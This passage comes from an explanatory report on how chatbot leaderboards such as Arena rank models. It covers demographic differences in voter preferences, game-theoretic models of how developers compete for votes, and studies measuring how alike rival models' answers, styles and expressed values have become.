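All developers face this rising standard, which gives them a reason to keep improving. But it doesn't determine whether accuracy, polish or something else would satisfy voters, so the standard alone doesn't necessarily make the developers' models alike.

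### Panels that record who is judging

Groups within Arena's crowd could disagree even if the crowd's overall ranking is stable. Prolific, a company that recruits paid participants for research, looked for such disagreement in its HUMAINE project. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports comparisons of 28 models by 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. Participants chose a topic, sent at least three messages to two unnamed models at once, and then judged them on five questions, including which was better overall. The researchers recruited balanced numbers from 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity or politics, and weighted the overall ranking to match census data.

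Rankings varied more by age than by politics or ethnicity. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older participants and came first overall.

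Some of this movement is probably chance, because each group supplied only about 130 to 190 comparisons per model. Ranks also exaggerate small differences when models are closely matched, as they are at the top of Arena's table. When people chose their own topics, their politics did little to change which models they liked, though left and right may want different answers on political subjects.

HUMAINE also shows that ordinary users struggle to judge some qualities in a short chat. Participants declared a tie in only 10% of cases when choosing the better model overall, but in 65% when asked about trust, ethics and safety. A more representative crowd would not by itself make the vote a good test of those qualities.

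Scale AI, a data-labelling company, collects votes from people at work or at leisure. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) explains that contributors to the company's Outlier platform get free use of leading models, and that the app sometimes shows them a second answer from an unnamed rival model. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) reports that they can decline to compare the answers and get no pay for voting. In *Introducing SEAL Showdown*, Gu (2025) contrasts these voters with the hobbyists she says popular leaderboards rely on.

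| | Arena's text voters | SEAL Showdown's voters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts in English | Slightly over half (mid-2025) | 64.8% |
| Prompts about coding | 25.8% (mid-2025) | 12.4% |
| Median age | Not published | 31 |
| With a college degree | Not published | 88.6% |
| Heavy voters | Top 1% cast 22% of votes (2023–24) | Users with 20 or more battles account for under 5% of battles |

Showdown depends less than Arena on programmers' questions and heavy voters, and its crowd is better documented. But that crowd is young, very highly educated and more English-speaking than Arena's, so it isn't a cross-section of the public.

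OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat led Showdown's ranking of 13 models in September 2025, after Scale adjusted for length, formatting and loading time. Before the adjustment, which moved it to fourth, Gemini 2.5 Pro was first. Gemini 2.5 Pro also led HUMAINE, and it had led Arena's ordinary ranking in April 2025. Before Scale's adjustment, then, three crowds recruited in very different ways had put the same model first, although the competing models weren't the same each time.

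Gu also reports that ChatGPT led among users aged 30 to 50 and in Europe, while Gemini tied with Claude and ChatGPT for first among people over 50, in Africa and in Oceania. The last three groups are among Showdown's smallest. Scale treats models as tied when their margins of error overlap, and small groups have wide margins, so Gemini may have tied there only because there were too few votes to separate the models. Gemini's popularity with older people is more credible because HUMAINE also found it, in balanced samples.

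Users' professions also affect which models they prefer. *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) analysed 108,176 battles, taking users' professions from their résumés, and found this effect even after allowing for topic. On coding tasks, software engineers favoured Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models more than other people did. The test shows that the effect is real, but it may be small, because a sample of that size can reveal very small differences.

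Professionals also ask harder questions. Gu and colleagues rated 61.2% of medical professionals' questions about medicine as highly difficult. Difficulty could matter as much as taste, because LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* found that models with similar scores on general prompts have scores that differ more when only the hardest prompts from expert users count.

The companies behind these panels have commercial interests. Petrova and colleagues all work for Prolific, and their argument for demographically balanced samples also promotes its service. Scale launched Showdown after losing notable customers and receiving $14.3 billion from Meta, according to OODA Loop's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena*. Showdown's first ranking nevertheless put Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in joint last place. Prolific has released its data, but Scale refuses to share its votes with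 outsiders, which makes it harder for developers to tune models to them and harder for anyone to check the results.

### What a different crowd could and couldn't change

A crowd matched to the general public would include more older people and probably fewer programmers. HUMAINE and Showdown suggest that this would change the order of closely ranked models and might change the leader. Long answers would probably still have an advantage, because Scale's users like them too. In Showdown, an answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won only 20%.

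Replacing the voters with experts would change individual votes more than the ranking. Miroyan and colleagues asked three experts to rejudge 100 search battles. When neither side called a tie, the experts agreed with the original voter 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Many of the disagreements would cancel out over thousands of battles, unless the experts consistently favoured particular models.

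People disagree more clearly when the answers express different values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a Meta-led study, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests with four possible answers. Two answers took opposite sides on a question of values, either traditional and religious versus secular, or physical and economic security versus personal autonomy. Another was balanced, and the last was the default answer of Meta's Llama 3.3. To someone grieving a loss, for example, a chatbot might offer the comfort of faith or say that healing takes time.

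In every country, the typical participant was near the middle, but substantial numbers preferred each combination of values. Because these differences exist within each country, changing the nationality of the voters would not be enough to capture them.

Voters can only express a preference among the answers they are shown. Zhang and colleagues gave the same requests to 21 models and found that the models' English answers matched only 41% of people's preferences, because nearly all the answers leaned towards secular values and personal autonomy. When a model wrote four separate answers to a request, on average only 15% of the sets contained one that leaned traditional. Asking for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%, so the models could write such answers but rarely did by default.

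Recruiting more varied judges doesn't solve this problem. For the PRISM dataset, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, including samples matched to the British and American censuses, and linked their backgrounds and stated preferences to their ratings of live conversations. Zhang and colleagues tried to use PRISM's data to train models towards each set of values, but standard methods worked poorly because the rated answers were too similar.

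The same would apply to Arena if its voters were perfectly representative. A voter who wanted a religious answer would usually have to choose between two secular ones, and the vote would record only which was better written or more helpful. Developers would not learn from these votes that people wanted a religious answer, even if millions of voters did.

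## What theory predicts when developers compete for one pool of votes

Even if Arena's visitors saw a full range of answers, the ranking could hide what a large minority of them wants and give developers a reason to neglect that minority. Both claims come from mathematical models, which show what could happen if voters and developers behaved as assumed, not that it has happened on Arena.

### How one ranking can shut out 40% of users

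*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example with six models, a to f. 60% of users rank the models in the order a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in the reverse order. In any pairing, the model earlier in the alphabet gets 60% of the votes. If every pair meets equally often, a wins 60% of its battles, b 56%, c 52%, d 48%, e 44% and f 40%, so the Bradley-Terry model ranks them from a to f.

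Suppose each user tries the top three models, a, b and c, and keeps the one they like best. The majority find their first choice among them, but these are the three models the minority like least, and the minority's favourite is in last place.

Now take a second population, made up of ten equal groups with ten different rankings.

| First choice | Share of users | Rankings, each held by 10% of users |
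| --- | --- | --- |
| a | 50% | abcfde, aebfdc, adefcb, adefbc, acdfeb |
| b | 30% | bedfac, bcefad, bcefda |
| c | 20% | cbdfea, cdafbe |

All fifteen pairings again split 60 to 40 in favour of the earlier letter, so the Bradley-Terry ranking is the same. But this time every user's favourite is in the top three. Everyone ranks f fourth, so nobody misses it.

No number of separate, anonymous votes could distinguish these two populations, but a second vote from the same person could. Everyone who prefers f to a also prefers f to b in the first population, while nobody prefers f to both in the second. Arena's formula loses this information because it does not include who cast each vote.

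Haghtalab and colleagues detect this kind of exclusion with local stability, a test borrowed from the theory of committee elections. The top k models fail if more than 1/k of users prefer the same outside model to all of them. In the first population, 40% of users prefer f to a, b and c, which exceeds the one-third limit for a top three, so the ranking fails. It also fails for the top four and top five, where the limits are 25% and 20%.

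Moving f up to third place would make the ranking pass the test at every length, because every user's favourite would be in the top three. But f would stand above c, d and e, although 60% of users prefer each of them to f, so a higher place would no longer mean that a model usually beats the models below it.

### A test built from Arena's votes

Haghtalab and colleagues looked for such failures in a simulation based on LMArena's 2025 release of about 140,000 battles. They used the 20 leading models and the 20 largest prompt categories, and treated each category as a group of users whose preferences cluster around that category's ranking. With tight clusters, the overall Bradley-Terry ranking failed the test for the top four and the top five. With looser clusters it failed only for the top five, and with very loose ones it always passed. The users were simulated because the public data don't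 contain any real voter's full ranking.

The failures also seem milder than the one in the six-model example. In the January version of Haghtalab and colleagues' paper, two simulated groups, with 17% and 13% of the users, put a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro first. It came sixth overall, which appears to explain why the top four and top five failed. But one group's second choice, the finished Gemini 2.5 Pro, came first overall, and the other's, an OpenAI model, came second. Local stability depends on how many users would prefer an excluded model, not on how much they lose without it.

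Haghtalab and colleagues propose an alternative ranking that adds one model per round, each chosen for users whom the earlier choices serve poorly. In the simulation, this ranking passed the test at every list length. The mathematical guarantee is far weaker because it allows the share of excluded users to reach roughly 64 times the limit, which places no restriction on lists of 64 models or fewer.

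The method also needs more from each voter than Arena usually gets. The site would have to track people from one battle to the next and choose each new pair based on their earlier answers, so the method can't work on votes that Arena has already collected. In a sample run, one version used 39,080 simulated users, who made a median of 24 comparisons each and at most 95. Another needed 74,150 users but a median of only five comparisons, which is more realistic because most Arena conversations end without a vote. Both versions assume that a user's ranking of the models doesn't change.

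### Why competition can pull models to the middle

In the first population, model f wins 40% of its battles. If its developer replaced it with a copy of a, the copy would tie with a and beat each of the other four models 60 to 40. This would raise the developer's win rate to 58% and improve its ranking, but the users who liked f best would lose it.

Something similar happens when tastes vary by degree. The standard analysis descends from Harold Hotelling's 1929 model of competing shops. Each chatbot's style is a point on a line from 0, brief and plain, to 1, long and effusive. Voters' ideal styles are spread evenly along the line, and everyone votes for the chatbot nearer their ideal. If two chatbots are at x and y, with x < y, the one at x wins every voter below the midpoint, (x + y)/2.

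Suppose voters' preferences are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and each voter chooses the nearer of two models. Models at 0.2 and 0.8 get half the votes each. If the first developer moves its model to 0.6, the midpoint becomes 0.7 and that model wins 70% of the votes. The second developer can then move its model to 0.59 and win 59.5%. The moves end only when both models are at 0.5, where either would lose votes by moving away. Voters are worse off with both models at 0.5, because their average distance from the nearer model is 0.25, compared with 0.125 if the models were at 0.25 and 0.75.

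This pull is stronger on a leaderboard of paired battles than in an ordinary market. Suppose ten developers all stand at 0.5 and one moves to 0.49. If customers could choose among all ten, its market share would rise from 10% to 49.5%, because it would be the nearest model for everyone below 0.495. On Arena, it would meet its rivals one at a time, and its share of the votes against each would fall from 50% to 49.5%.

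Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility*, reach a related result for models with different strengths. They assume that users choose a chatbot separately for each task, and usually but not always pick the better one. Each developer tries to maximise its win rate, the chance that users pick its model, averaged over tasks.

A small example using the formula shows the problem. An existing chatbot is worth 4 to users on one task and 0 on another. A new developer can divide 5 units of value between the two tasks. It could build a slightly better copy of the existing chatbot, worth 4.5 on the first task and 0.5 on the second, or a specialist in the neglected task, worth 0 on the first and 5 on the second.

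| New chatbot | Average win rate | Average value that users receive | Average weighted win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slightly better copy | 62% | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Specialist in the neglected task | 51% | 4.4 | 2.5 |

The copy has the better win rate because it is a little ahead on both tasks. The specialist wins one task by a huge margin, but the extra margin adds almost nothing to its win rate, since a model can't win more than 100% of the votes. Users would get nearly twice as much value if the developer built the specialist.

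Donahue and Raghavan therefore propose a weighted win rate, which multiplies a model's chance of being chosen by the value of its answer. In this case it favours the specialist. To use it, a leaderboard would have to ask voters to rate answers, for example from one to five stars, as well as choose between them. But voters don't share a standard for ratings, which is why Arena's founders had them compare answers in pairs.

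Real models have not all become copies in this sense. Donahue and Raghavan point to Max, an Arena service that picks a model for each prompt and scored higher than any single model. Choosing between models could not help if they were interchangeable.

### What can keep models apart

The line from brief to effusive leaves out most of the ways chatbots differ. With more dimensions, there may be no position that a rival can't beat. If three equal groups of voters have ideals at the corners of a triangle, then wherever a model stands, a rival can find a spot closer to two of the corners and take two thirds of the votes. Developers would then keep moving their models instead of settling at one point, although the models might all stay in the same central area.

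Developers can also aim at different leaderboards. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a developer benefits from coming first in any class that matters to it, such as open-weight models or models below a certain price. Without that assumption, it would be hard to explain why developers enter models that cannot win overall, as OpenAI did in 2025 with open-weight models that were clearly weaker than its best closed ones. But if the same voters decide every class, the winners all have to suit the same taste. Separate leaderboards protect variety better when they measure something other than that taste, as Arena's factuality and agent rankings do.

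People who pay for chatbots may want different things from people who vote on them. Wei, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Market Games for Generative Models*, study platforms that pick a model from a common pool and then compete for users, each of whom goes to the platform that suits them best. In one of their examples there are two platforms, two models and two equally large groups of users:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
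| --- | --- | --- |
| Score with group A | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Score with group B | 0.35 | 0.80 |

Model 2 has a much higher average, yet the platforms choose different models. The platform with model 1 attracts all of group A and earns 0.45. If it switched to model 2, the platforms would split both groups and it would earn 0.41. A leaderboard with somewhat random votes would rank model 1 lower, because group A barely prefers it and group B strongly dislikes it. A platform can therefore earn more by keeping a model that ranks poorly.

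A dominant group can remove this protection. Suppose one model leads every other by at least ρ in the largest group, and differs from the others by at most Γ in the remaining groups. Wei and colleagues prove that it is stable for all platforms to choose that model if the largest group's share of users is at least

1 − 1 / (1 + 2Γ/ρ)

The threshold is two thirds of users when Γ equals ρ, and half of users when Γ is half of ρ. Giving platforms more models to choose from doesn't always help users either. When Wei and colleagues added a third model to the example above, both platforms switched to it, and the average user's score fell from 0.85 to 0.84.

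Changing a model also costs money, and the cost differs between developers. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, describe a game in which each developer divides its investment among capabilities such as mathematics and coding. Developer i tries to maximise

average over rivals j of [ Σₖ wₖ σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ) ] − cost of investment

Here θᵢₖ is the developer's strength in capability k, and wₖ is the weight of that capability in the ranking. The function σ turns a difference in strength into a chance of winning, as the Bradley-Terry formula does.

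In one example, two capabilities carry equal weight in the ranking, and each developer gets four times as much as its rival from the same investment in its own speciality. Each invests only in that speciality, even though both face the same ranking. In another example, the developers turn investment into capability in very different ways, but one capability carries 65% of the weight. Both end up strong in that capability and weak in the other, with almost identical profiles. Whoever sets a leaderboard's weights can therefore influence whether developers specialise in different capabilities.

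Their game describes competition over capabilities better than competition over style. Nearly everyone wants a chatbot to be better at both mathematics and coding, and a developer can improve both. But a developer can't make the same answer both brief and long, so competition over conflicting tastes is closer to Hotelling's model, in which competitors choose positions along a line.

Raman and colleagues also examined Arena's category rankings from March 2024 to September 2026. Across 106 occasions on which one of 12 developers got a new top model, developers improved on average 4.8 points more in a category for every 10 points further they had trailed the best rival there. This could happen because developers watch the leaderboard and work on their weak spots, or because weaknesses are easier to fix than strengths are to extend, even for developers who ignore the leaderboard. They don't claim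 that the ranking caused the pattern, and they found that developers kept some distinct strengths.

### Monoculture without a leaderboard

Algorithmic monoculture usually means that many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms and so tend to make the same mistakes. Raman and colleagues use the term for developers whose models have the same relative strengths. They prove that this can happen when developers turn investment into capability in similar ways, as rivals that train on much of the same web text may well do.

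Such results don't require a shared ranking. *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (Jagadeesan et al., 2023) studies competing developers that all have the same data and methods. Whether they choose the same model depends on how well the data represent each case, and better representations can produce monoculture as a side effect.

Other models of competition predict more variety. In *A Market for Accuracy* (Einav and Rosenfeld, 2025), developers of classifiers, which sort cases into categories, compete for users who want correct predictions. The developers have an incentive to differ, and will give up some overall accuracy to be right where a rival is wrong. With two developers, neither can take more than two thirds of the market. In *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024), the competitors all use generative AI tools, and stronger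 competition likewise encourages them to differ from one another.

These results are consistent with one another because they assume developers pursue different rewards. Being the only developer to serve a group is valuable when all its members can choose that developer, but much less valuable when the reward is an average over paired battles in which everybody votes. In theory, then, how similar Arena makes chatbots depends on how much developers care about their rank compared with their sales, which none of these theoretical models can determine.

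### Rankings that keep disagreement visible

One remedy is to rank chatbots separately for each prompt instead of averaging over all prompts. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) train a language model on past battles to read a prompt and estimate each chatbot's Bradley-Terry strength on it. A chatbot can then rank high for a coding prompt and low for a poetry prompt.

Readers could also decide for themselves which prompts should count. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, sorted 135,634 Arena votes on 53 models by subject and built a tool that lets people select and weight categories. The overall ranking has a correlation above 0.93 with the ranking for applied engineering, but only 0.60 with the one for data processing and analysis (1 would mean the same order). None of Anthropic's eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were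 in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1, 19th overall, came first in mathematics. Some of the largest shifts are probably luck, since small categories have few votes and, with 53 models, a few are likely to move a long way by chance.

Ten people who had built or evaluated AI models tried the tool in interviews. Jung and colleagues conclude that it can help users read a leaderboard more critically, but they did not test whether it would change what developers build. It might, because the developer of a specialist model could advertise a first place in its category. Within each category, developers would still be pulled towards the typical taste of the people who send that kind of prompt.

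Neither remedy helps when people ask the same question and want different answers. Jung and colleagues found 81 decisive battles about political or historical disputes in which one answer took a side and the other presented several viewpoints. The answer with several viewpoints won 46% of them, which is too close to half to show a preference in so small a sample. Voters may not have cared whether an answer took a side, or some may have strongly wanted balance while others strongly wanted their own side supported, so that their votes cancelled out. A ranking by prompt or by subject would average these two groups together. To separate them, Arena would have to link several votes from the same person, as the method of Haghtalab and colleagues requires, or ask voters about themselves.

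## How alike rival developers' models have become

How alike rival developers' chatbots appear depends on what researchers compare. The models often give the same answers to open-ended questions and lean the same way in several tests of values, but their writing differs enough for a simple program to tell them apart. Similar content doesn't necessarily mean similar style or values. For example, two chatbots can offer the same metaphor in recognisably different prose.

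### Open-ended answers

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 100 open-ended requests from real users to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They used an embedding model to compare the answers. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They measured the similarity of two answers as the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is near 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones.

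The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 71% to 82%. DeepSeek-V3 scored 82% with one of Alibaba's Qwen models and 81% with OpenAI's GPT-4o. These figures don't measure the proportion of words or ideas that the models share, but some wording was identical. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". The paper also gives an example of two identical answers, but this is weaker evidence about rivals because both came from Qwen models.

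The main difficulty is knowing what level of similarity to expect. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests as a reference, and these are only 10% to 20% similar. But any two answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) picked out pairs of answers from 43 of the original models that met the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 70% to 72%, and between 20% and 32% of them passed 80%, which Schaeffer and colleagues treat as the original paper's threshold for convergence.

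Some of the effect remains under this stricter comparison. In one of the original tests, 61% of pairs passed the threshold, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, but that test compared answers from the same model. For rival models, the nearest comparison is between their average similarity of 71% to 82% and the 70% to 72% typical of answers with different ideas. By that standard, the least similar models are hardly closer than two answers with different ideas, and the most similar are about ten points closer.

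Jiang and colleagues described models' answers when asked for a metaphor about time as two clusters, one about a river and one about a weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the comparison in each of those answers, 90% mentioned a river and only 3% mentioned weaving. In 750 new answers from 15 models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80% mentioned a river. The models agreed on one idea more than the original description suggests, though time was among the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

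People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither paper shows how often people would make the comparison when given the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

### One-word answers

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) avoids embeddings by asking models for single words, and also compares the models with people. He put each of 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only.", to each of 105 models eight times. In 28 of the 96 categories, one word made up at least 80% of the answers. Oak accounted for 95% of the trees, hammer for 95% of the tools and carrot for 92% of the vegetables. When asked simply to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time.

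Agreement was weaker in other categories. The most common answer took 58% in the median category, and the most common virtue, honesty, took only 23%.

Oak was just as dominant when Parikh let the models reply freely, so the one-word limit doesn't create this agreement. The models also don't simply favour common words. The top answer averaged 63%, but it would have averaged 12% if the models had chosen among the answers in proportion to how often each word appears in writing.

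For 20 of the categories, Parikh could compare the models with people who had listed examples for psychologists. The most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's first answers. When asked for a tree, only 31% of people said oak. The models were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. The clearest exception was countries, where 66% of people named the United States and the models named it twice in 820 answers. The comparison isn't exact, because the people were American undergraduates around 2004 who were listing as many examples as they could. A broader group would probably have varied more.

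Asking for something unusual increased variety less than one might expect. Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit and got 12 different fruits, up from four with the ordinary prompt, but durian and rambutan made up 78% of the answers.

He also gave each model a score for how far its answers depart from everyone else's. Apart from a small correction for answers that no other model gave, each answer scores

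surprisal = −log₂(share of the other models' answers that are the same)

An answer scores 1 bit if half of the other models' answers match it, and 2 bits if a quarter do. A model's score is the average over all its answers, so a low score means its answers usually match the others'. Scores ranged from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4. The leading American developers' models averaged 1.54 and the Chinese developers' 1.59, while small open models averaged 2.33.

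### Changes between releases

The table shows scores for three releases from each of the six families that Parikh followed over time.

| Family | Early release | Middle release | Recent release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT (OpenAI) | GPT-3.5 Turbo: 2.06 | GPT-5: 1.47 | GPT-6.1 Sol: 1.24 |
| Gemini (Google) | 2.5 Pro: 2.11 | 3.1 Pro: 1.34 | 3.8 Flash: 1.20 |
| Grok (xAI) | 4.20: 1.82 | 4.3: 1.44 | 4.7: 1.20 |
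| Qwen (Alibaba) | 2.5 72B: 1.98 | Qwen3 235B: 1.25 | 3.8 2.4T: 1.20 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 3 Haiku: 2.29 | Opus 4.5: 1.00 | Sonnet 5.5: 1.98 |
| DeepSeek | V3-0324: 1.61 | V3.2: 3.23 | V4 Pro: 1.81 |

GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen became more conformist. Claude did too, until its fifth generation moved unevenly away from the consensus. Fable 5 scored 1.76 and Opus 5 scored 1.67, but Sonnet 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 scored between 1.19 and 1.35. DeepSeek's scores showed no consistent trend.

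Together, the six families show only a weak trend towards conformity. When Parikh compared small models only with small ones and large models only with large ones, the trend shrank so much that chance could easily explain it. He therefore describes a decline in four of the six families rather than a general law.

Parikh tested whether new models score as conformist only because most of the 105 models are recent and resemble them. When three periods were given equal weight, the ranking hardly changed. However, part of the change between releases may come from the spread of models that reason before answering. Among 25 models that let users switch reasoning off, the average score was 1.54 with their usual settings and 2.10 without reasoning.

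*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) reports a more general trend, found using embeddings. The researchers tested 68 models that 12 developers released between March 2023 and July 2026. They divided the releases into nine successive periods and compared only models from different developers within the same period. They measured distance, or 1 minus the similarity.

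On a psychological test that asks for original uses of everyday objects, the average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the 100 requests used in "Artificial Hivemind", it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Patel and colleagues repeated the calculation 1,000 times with different models representing each developer, and the distance fell every time.

The lack of a human baseline matters less here, because the same measure applies at both ends of the period. But a change in style could still be mistaken for a change in content. In a pilot, Parikh found that an embedding measure made one of Baidu's Ernie models look like the clearest outlier in content because its answers were long-winded and formatted differently. When answers were limited to one word, the same model agreed with the others more than most did. If developers' models have all begun to write long lists with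 bold headings, their answers may move closer together in an embedding even if their ideas are as varied as before.

A study of how models read also points to growing agreement. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) asked 18 models from 11 developers to rank the sentences of 120 web documents by importance. They compared the top fifth of each ranking with passages that readers had highlighted for their own purposes on Glasp, the authors' platform. In a typical document of 70 sentences, each selection contained 14. Two readers' selections had about 4 sentences in common, while those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 had nearly 9.

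Much of that overlap arises because everyone favours sentences in certain positions and of certain lengths. With this part removed, two readers shared 0.6 of a sentence, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 shared 2.8, and a typical pair of models from different developers shared about 1.2. Two models from 2024 shared about 0.8, compared with 2.5 for two from 2026, though Nakayashiki and Watanabe couldn't tell whether this was because the models were newer or because they were larger. Some of the gap between models and people may come from the instructions, since the models had to rank every sentence by importance while readers marked whatever they wanted to keep. When Nakayashiki and Watanabe made the two procedures more alike, the gap between the leading pair and the readers halved.

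### Style and telltale habits

Chatbots' styles also moved in the same direction. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) compared answers from Arena battles in the summer of 2024 with answers from April to July 2025. The later answers were twice as long on average. The number of bold passages per answer rose from about 6 to 18, and the number of bullet points rose from 5 to 14–15. The share of answers with a positive tone rose from 12% to 18%.

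The developers didn't all move together, however. Caoui estimated each model's habits after allowing for the topic and the date:

| Feature | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length of answers | Long | Among the longest, with xAI | Short |
| Answers with tables | 30–40% for o3 and o4-mini | 24% for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Few |
| Positive tone in newer models | More common | More common | Little change |
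| Assertive tone over time | More common | More common | Fairly stable |

OpenAI's newer models used simpler words than its older ones, while Anthropic's newer models used more complex words. The average chatbot on Arena came to give longer and more heavily formatted responses, but some differences between developers persisted or grew.

Most of the shared changes were towards traits that Arena's voters favour. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) had an AI model judge which answer in each battle showed more of a given trait, then measured how well its choices matched the votes. The scale runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship between the trait and the vote. Structured formatting scored 0.17, length 0.16, confidence 0.10 and conciseness −0.09.

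Arena's voters are not the only people who prefer longer responses. In MultiPref, a separate collection of human judgments, the same method gave length a score of 0.30 to 0.37, depending on which annotators were judging. The growth in length between 2024 and 2025 is therefore consistent with Arena's influence, but equally consistent with the influence of other kinds of human feedback.

Developers can also change these habits quickly. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) examines formatting and em dash use in twelve models from five developers. Meta's Llama models used no em dashes in about 40,000 words. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 used far fewer em dashes than its predecessors, and no headings, lists or bold text, even without being told to avoid them. When several models explain what HTTP stands for in an example from Findeis and colleagues, GPT-5.5 is brief, while a Claude model gives the longest answer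 and uses more bold text and emojis. A single example can't establish a trend, but it is a reason not to assume that the differences of 2025 still hold.

*Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) compares texts that models generated in 2024 and 2026. Text length seems to depend partly on when the model came out, but each model has a fairly consistent style, with its own typical sentence length.

Classifiers can use such habits to identify which model wrote an answer. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports very high accuracy, which stayed high when the researchers told the models what length and format to use. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026), Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues tried to remove the clues one by one. They trained a simple classifier on answers from eight models, one each from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek, Claude, Gemini and GPT families.

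| Text given to the classifier | Correct identifications |
| --- | --- |
| Original answer | 81% |
| Without its opening and closing words, formatting, capitals and punctuation | 67% |
| Rewritten in full by another language model | 72% |
| Rewritten and then stripped in the same way | 56% |
| Guessing at random | 12.5% |

Half of the prompts came from the collection that Jiang and colleagues used to show how alike models are, but the two findings are compatible. If every model compares time to a river, while one usually begins "Time is" and another "Think of time as", their answers will be close in meaning and easy to tell apart. A classifier can rely on small statistical habits that no reader would notice, so 81% accuracy doesn't mean that people would find the eight models very different. It does rule out the idea that preference tuning has given them all the same voice. Modarres and colleagues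 tested the models at a single point in time, so their result doesn't show whether identification is getting harder.

### Expressed values

A model's values are harder to measure, because researchers can only record its answers to questions. The *AI Values Dashboard* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2026), a website from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, reports how models choose between two people, companies or countries. The questions include which of two countries the model would rather see gain influence and which of two people it trusts more to do the right thing. The researchers ask each question with the two options in both orders and turn the choices into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model.

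Phan and colleagues evaluated six models from five developers: two from Anthropic and one each from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and xAI. Parikh summarises the result as models ranking the world nearly identically. Phan and colleagues report "clear differences in who AIs favor", which is consistent with Parikh's summary if the models share the same favourites.

A shared ranking could reflect the reputations of famous people and countries in the web text that all developers use, rather than values the developers taught their models. The method also forces a choice and drops refusals, which can hide differences in how often models decline to answer. A model that usually declines to rank politicians will look the same as one that ranks them readily, as long as both make the same choices when they do answer.

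In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) put questions of legal judgment to 26 models from six developers and to 500 people. They asked, for example, how many days the government can reasonably detain an immigrant before deportation, and how much a city can charge for a permit to demonstrate. About half of the people gave a reasonable figure and the rest gave an ideal one, while the models gave only reasonable figures.

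The models' answers were broadly in line with people's but varied less. They also tended to favour the government and corporations more, and were closer to the answers of white, male, older and more educated participants. The researchers call these findings suggestive and ask for more systematic work. Removing outliers probably didn't create the difference in variety, since the researchers removed them from both groups and people's answers varied more even before that.

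These results fit Zhang and colleagues' survey of 21 models, in which nearly all the answers leaned towards secular values and personal autonomy. In all three cases, models from different developers tended to lean the same way on questions where people disagree.

None of these tests shows much about how a model ranks its aims. Most chatbots are supposed to be honest, kind, useful and careful about harm, so they will look alike on questions that involve only one of these aims. A better test would make two aims conflict, for example by having a user ask for help telling a dying relative a comforting lie, or for private information about someone who may be in danger. Developers write their own guidelines for such cases, as OpenAI does in its public Model Spec, so their models could share a general outlook and still act differently when aims conflict. The test would have to count refusals and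 partial answers as choices, because a developer's priorities may show most clearly in what its model declines to do.

### Likeness and the leaderboard

None of these studies tests whether models become more alike as they climb Arena's ranking or as the site gains influence. Four models appear both in the Arena scores of 22 November 2026 given earlier and in Parikh's census:

| Model | Arena score | Census score (lower is more conformist) |
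| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 1,507 | 1.35 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 1,498 | 1.14 |
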